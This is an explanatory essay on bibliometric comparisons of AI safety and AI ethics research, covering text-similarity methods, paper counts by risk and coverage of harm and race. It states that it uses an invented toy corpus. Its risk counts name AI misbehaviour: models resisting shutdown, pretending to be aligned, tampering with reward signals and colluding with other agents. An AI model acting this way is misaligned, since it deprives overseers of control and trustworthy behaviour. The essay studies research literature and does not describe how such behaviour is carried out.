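Comparing the texts of papers can show that two researchers are working on the same problem even if they have never written together or cited each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 safety and ethics papers and found that the wording of the two literatures has become more similar. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers mention harm to people about as rarely as they did in 2020 to 2022. Both findings can be right, because papers can use similar words for different purposes.

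### Three ways to compare texts

A *co-occurrence map* links two words when they appear in the same title or abstract, and each further text that contains both makes the link stronger. Take the two safety papers and two ethics papers from the invented corpus, and suppose their abstracts contain these words:

- B (safety): raters, training, flattery
- C (ethics): raters, training, dialect
- D (safety): explanation, network
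- E (ethics): explanation, network, loans

"Raters" and "training" have a link of strength 2, and so do "explanation" and "network". All other links have strength 1, and none joins a word from B or C to a word from D or E. VOSviewer, a standard program for such maps, would therefore group the words into two clusters, one about ratings and one about explanations. Each cluster comes from one safety paper and one ethics paper.

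The result depends on which words the analyst leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left words that occurred fewer than four times out of their maps. In the example, dropping words that occur only once would remove "flattery", "dialect" and "loans", the only words that distinguish the safety papers from the ethics papers, so the two fields would look identical.

*Topic modelling* groups documents instead of words. BERTopic, a program for this, turns each title and abstract into an embedding, reduces the embedding to a few numbers, groups the documents that lie close together and labels each group with its most typical words. It gives a word the weight

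n × log(1 + A / N),

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the group, N is the number of times it occurs in all groups, and A is the average number of words per group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 words each. "Model" occurs 10 times in both, and "dialect" occurs 8 times in one and never in the other. In that group "model" gets a weight of 17.9 and "dialect" gets 20.8, so "dialect" comes first in the label although "model" is more frequent.

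*Average cosine similarity* reduces the comparison to one number. Two of the four safety–ethics pairs in the invented corpus have a similarity of 0.95 and two have 0.32, for an average of 0.63. Four moderately similar pairs could have the same average, so a reader can't tell from the average whether a few papers are near-duplicates or all of them are moderately similar.

### Earlier maps of safety alone

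The first text studies included no ethics papers for comparison. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and forum posts and used software to group them by topic, without specifying the topics in advance. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the result as five clusters, which include work on agents trained to act in an environment, theoretical foundations, "tools" such as language models, and understanding human preferences and stopping AI systems from acting against them.

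In their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues report that posts on the Alignment Forum grew rapidly from 2012 to 2022 while alignment papers on arXiv seemed to decline. The decline was spurious, and they corrected the published dataset.

For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which words occur together in 383 safety papers. The largest of the four clusters contains words about people and society, such as trust and accountability. The others cover reinforcement learning under constraints, supervised learning (mostly classification), and adversarial attacks. They also sorted the papers by the risk they address. The most papers addressed noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. The fewest addressed undesirable behaviour, a category that covers agents that resist correction and includes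 the few papers directly about existential risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They compare work on robust classifiers to reliability engineering, work on constrained agents to control theory, and work on attacks to cybersecurity.

The review's search partly produced this result, because one of its terms was "robust", which is also the usual statistical word for methods that cope with outliers. But the review excluded papers without a clear safety motive, so it is good evidence that many people with such a motive work on ordinary engineering problems. Because it leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, it is a poor guide to how common their work is in the safety literature as a whole.

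### What each literature has to itself

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) first compared how often each word occurs in the safety and ethics corpora, with a correction that keeps very rare words from looking extremely distinctive. Words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition, recourse (a person's means of challenging or changing a decision) and public participation occur almost only in ethics papers. Safety papers are almost alone in using "catastrophic", "backdoor", "out-of-distribution" and the names of recent techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings.

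They used VOSviewer and BERTopic only to explore the corpora, because the maps were too coarse for comparing individual risks. To compare risks, they drew up 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, plus 149 categories of methods for reducing risk. One of the researchers then coded all 3,550 papers by title and abstract, assigning each paper up to three categories of each kind.

Nearly half of the ethics papers (843 of 1,770) are about bias in automated decisions. Safety papers are spread much more widely across subjects. Their most common risk is "suboptimal modelling choices", with 282 of 1,780 papers, which fits the review's picture of safety research as ordinary engineering. Risks that are prominent in public debate have far fewer papers: 37 on systems that improve themselves, 34 on resistance to being shut down, 33 on models that only pretend to be aligned, and 21 on weapons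 design.

The coder went through the papers twice, first using the categories of each paper's own field and then using all the categories. Although a safety paper could therefore receive an ethics category, some risks still appeared almost entirely in one field. Harm to the climate, surveillance of workers and data collection without consent appeared in ethics papers, while tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI agents and unfaithful chains of thought (written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer) appeared in safety papers. Methods also differ by field. Participatory research is almost absent from the safety corpus, and monitoring of chains of thought is absent from the ethics corpus.

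### Shared concerns and methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list seven concerns that both literatures address: explainability, wrongly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque data, distribution shift and malicious use. Shared methods include learning human values, defending against attacks, and auditing and explaining models. The counts below come from the first round of coding. The two lists of categories aren't identical, so the nearest categories are matched.

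| Subject | Ethics papers (of 1,770) | Safety papers (of 1,780) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 153 | 150 |
| Missing or inadequate explanations | 152 | 132 |
| Learning human values or preferences | 114 | 122 |
| Unreliable benchmarks and results | up to 62 | 123 |
| Distribution shift | 31 | 119 |
| Defence against adversarial attacks | 28 | 131 |
| Jailbreaking | 7 | 82 |

The overlap is large in the top three rows but small at the bottom. At most 33 ethics papers, or under 2%, cover malicious uses of any kind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention machine unlearning, which removes specific information from a trained model, as an area of overlap, but only one ethics paper is in that category.

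Ethics and safety researchers often study the same subject but ask different questions about it. Ethics researchers want explanations that help a rejected loan applicant respond to the decision or hold somebody accountable, while safety researchers want to understand the network well enough to prevent failures. When studying distribution shift, safety researchers ask whether a system still performs well in new conditions, and ethics researchers ask whether it remains fair. The answers can differ, because a hospital's classifier could keep its overall accuracy when the patient population changes but become less accurate for one group of patients.

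Only one person coded the papers, so there is no second set of labels to show how much the counts depend on that person's judgment. The coder worked through the papers in random order, so a gradual change in standards shouldn't look like a trend over time. Random order doesn't correct a constant bias, such as identifying audits too readily, which would have raised both numbers in the first row.

Papers on language models and human values are an obvious place to look for common ground. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) started with 37,260 abstracts, most of them on other subjects. Filtering by keyword reduced them to 1,089, and removing clusters on other topics left 790. Annotators read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment, so more than a third of the papers left after both automatic steps were not. Of the 497, 281 dealt with text and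 had a sociotechnical focus, treating alignment as a social problem as well as a technical one. Many used "alignment" without making clear what the system should align with, and neither clustering nor human labels alone fully resolved the ambiguity. An automatic comparison could easily count two such papers as sharing a subject just because they both use the word.

### Rising similarity

For each year, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated the average cosine similarity over all pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper, and found that it rises over time. They also compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of the whole ethics corpus, and each year's ethics papers with that of the whole safety corpus. Safety papers have moved towards the ethics average more than ethics papers have moved towards the safety average. The researchers suggest that the meanings of the two literatures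 may be converging, but caution that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. They plot the trend in a chart but do not give its size in their discussion.

An average over all pairs is a poor test of convergence. If every embedding has a length of 1, the average cosine is

s = m_S · m_E = |m_S| |m_E| cos θ,

where m_S and m_E are the average embeddings of the safety and ethics papers and θ is the angle between them. The length of an average embedding is close to 1 when a literature's papers are all alike and close to 0 when they are widely scattered. The average similarity therefore rises if the two literatures move closer together (a smaller θ), but it also rises if either becomes more uniform internally.

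The mean similarity of safety papers to the ethics average can rise even if the centre of the safety literature doesn't move. Suppose the ethics average lies 60 degrees from the safety average, and each year has two safety papers, one on either side of the safety average. If both papers lie 60 degrees from the safety average in one year, their mean cosine similarity to the ethics average is 0.25. If both lie only 20 degrees from it in a later year, the mean rises to 0.47.

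The average also responds more to style than to a new shared subject. In a year with 200 safety papers and 200 ethics papers, there are 40,000 pairs. If 20 papers from each side take up the same problem, the similarity of 400 pairs might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average would rise by only 0.007. A slight change in writing style across all the papers that added 0.01 to every pair's similarity would raise the average more.

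The composition of the safety corpus has probably changed too. The 383 papers from the review all date from 2023 or earlier, and some of the organisations behind the other papers are recent, such as the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Others, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write a lot about policy, and a paper on regulation is likely to resemble an ethics paper. If policy papers had a similarity of 0.4 to the ethics average and technical papers had 0.2, an increase in the share of policy papers from 10% to 30% would raise the safety corpus's average similarity from 0.22 to 0.26, even if no author wrote differently.

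The last point on the chart may compare about half a year of safety papers with a full year of ethics papers. The stated collection date is 9 July 2025, but the examples from the ethics corpus include AIES papers from October 2025.

Both literatures have also taken up language models. In Silva and Oduro's data, about 79 papers focused on race study language models or other generative systems, and the yearly number rose from 1 in 2020 to 37 in 2025. Safety papers also moved toward language models, from trying to understand models in general to attacking and constraining chatbots. A paper on a chatbot's treatment of dialect and a paper on tricking the chatbot into giving dangerous instructions will share many words because they study the same system, even though their concerns differ.

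The finding that most of the change in similarity came from the safety literature seems credible, because Silva and Oduro's categories show the same asymmetry. Fairness stays near 40% of ethics papers throughout and privacy near 22%, while the mix of safety topics changes completely. This doesn't show whether safety researchers became interested in ethical questions or new kinds of papers joined the corpus.

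### Safety papers seldom mention harm to people

Silva and Oduro had a language model record whether each abstract mentions any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 (11.3%) had such a mention, compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics papers (77.8%). The safety share changed little, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. One would expect it to rise more if safety researchers were taking on the concerns of ethics.

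Some of the gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which almost guarantees a high figure for ethics. They also instructed the model not to count catastrophic risk alone, or generic "harmful content", as a mention of harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore count as mentioning no such harm. The 11.3% is best read as the share of safety papers that mention the kind of harm ethics researchers study.

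A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers for this label (kappa 0.70). They disagreed on 15%, which is more than the 11.3% of safety papers that mention harm, so that 11.3% could be off by several points. Errors of that size can't account for the 66-point gap, but they could hide a modest trend.

The earlier period's 10.6% also comes from a small sample, about 17 of 160 papers, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 16%. The data can't rule out that harm mentions rose by half or that they fell by a third.

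What the papers are about changed as well, and the subfields differ widely in how often they mention harm:

| Subfield | Safety papers that mention harm to people |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 5% |
| Adversarial robustness | 7% |
| Safeguards | 8% |
| Alignment training | 17% |
| Red-teaming | 22% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 26% |
| Auditing | 46% |

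Between 2020 and 2025, research shifted from interpretability towards attacking, defending and constraining models. If papers in each subfield had always mentioned harm at their present rate, this shift alone would have raised the overall share mentioning harm from between 4% and 7% to 11% or 12%. The share stayed flat, so papers within a subfield may have become less likely to mention harm, though this is weak evidence because the earlier period has only 17 papers.

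The two literatures also use different vocabulary. Safety abstracts describe what a model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts describe who is affected, with words such as "groups" and "unfair". Only 8.8% of safety papers use ethics vocabulary for the harm they discuss, including 3.5% that use both vocabularies. Another 37% discuss no harm.

### Race and the effect of the definitions

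Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought in an argument about controlling advanced AI. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities.

Silva and Oduro interpret this through Sylvia Wynter, a scholar of Black studies, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety researchers do the same when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are mere bias, and that this distinction depends on who is harmed rather than how severely.

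Their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics, so they test whether race is absent from safety research using three measures that they describe as independent of the label: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where papers focused on race appear.

Counting mentions of race in safety papers depends on how papers were labelled, because the rules had already moved most of the relevant papers to ethics. Measuring the vocabulary that papers use is better. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the racial harm even partly in safety terms. Even papers on safety's own tools use ethics terms, such as those showing that toxicity filters penalise speakers of African American English. However, the model that coded the vocabulary was given each paper's ethics or safety label, as was the second model used as a check. The 254 papers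 could easily be coded again with the labels hidden.

Publication venues are the most independent evidence. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race, compared with 34% of ethics papers in general. Research on race is therefore further than other ethics research from the venues where safety papers appear.

Much of the reason safety papers rarely mention race is that they rarely mention people at all. At most 13% of the ethics papers that mention harm to people also mention race. At that rate, up to 33 of the 246 safety papers that mention harm would also mention race, but no more than 8 do. That difference needs a further explanation, and the rule that assigns bias research to ethics could account for much of it. The counts can't be used to test Wynter's account of why the boundary lies where it does.

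These results conflict less with the trend Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found than they seem to. Conference papers on policy, strategy and AI welfare make up only 1.3% of the safety literature in Silva and Oduro's study, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected work from institutes devoted to governance. Policy writing on safety may be moving closer to ethics without safety conference papers doing the same.

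### Telling a shared subject from a shared style

Each explanation of the rising similarity predicts something different, and the released papers and code make most of the predictions testable.

| Possible cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Researchers in both fields take up the same problems | More safety papers have an ethics paper among their closest matches, and readers agree that the two address the same problem |
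| Safety papers become more alike | Similarity between pairs of safety papers rises as well, and the angle between the two averages stays the same |
| New organisations enter the corpus | The rise disappears among organisations that published throughout the period |
| Everyone writes about language models | The rise disappears when terms such as "language model" and "prompt" are masked |
| AI tools make prose more uniform | The rise starts after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and safety papers also become more similar to papers on unrelated subjects |

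A comparison group would deal with several of these at once. Let s(S, E) be the similarity between safety and ethics papers, and s(S, M) the similarity between safety papers and mainstream papers on language processing. The useful quantity is

D = [change in s(S, E)] − [change in s(S, M)].

If s(S, E) rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and s(S, M) rises from 0.30 to 0.36, D is zero. Safety papers have then moved toward ethics papers only as much as toward language processing papers in general, and a shared object of study or a shared style would be enough to explain the rise in s(S, E).

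A researcher could remove the effect of writing style more directly by reducing each abstract to a short list of the problem, the method and the people affected, then comparing the lists. A language model could write the lists, provided that the researcher uses the same model for every year and has people check a sample. Comparing each item separately would also show whether the fields are converging on methods while still disagreeing about whom AI harms.

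People should then read some of the closest matches. Two readers who don't know the year or the source could judge whether both papers in a pair address the same problem, using, say, 200 pairs from each of 2019, 2022 and 2025. They should also check whether the later paper cites the earlier one, to tell whether it used the other field's work or rediscovered it.
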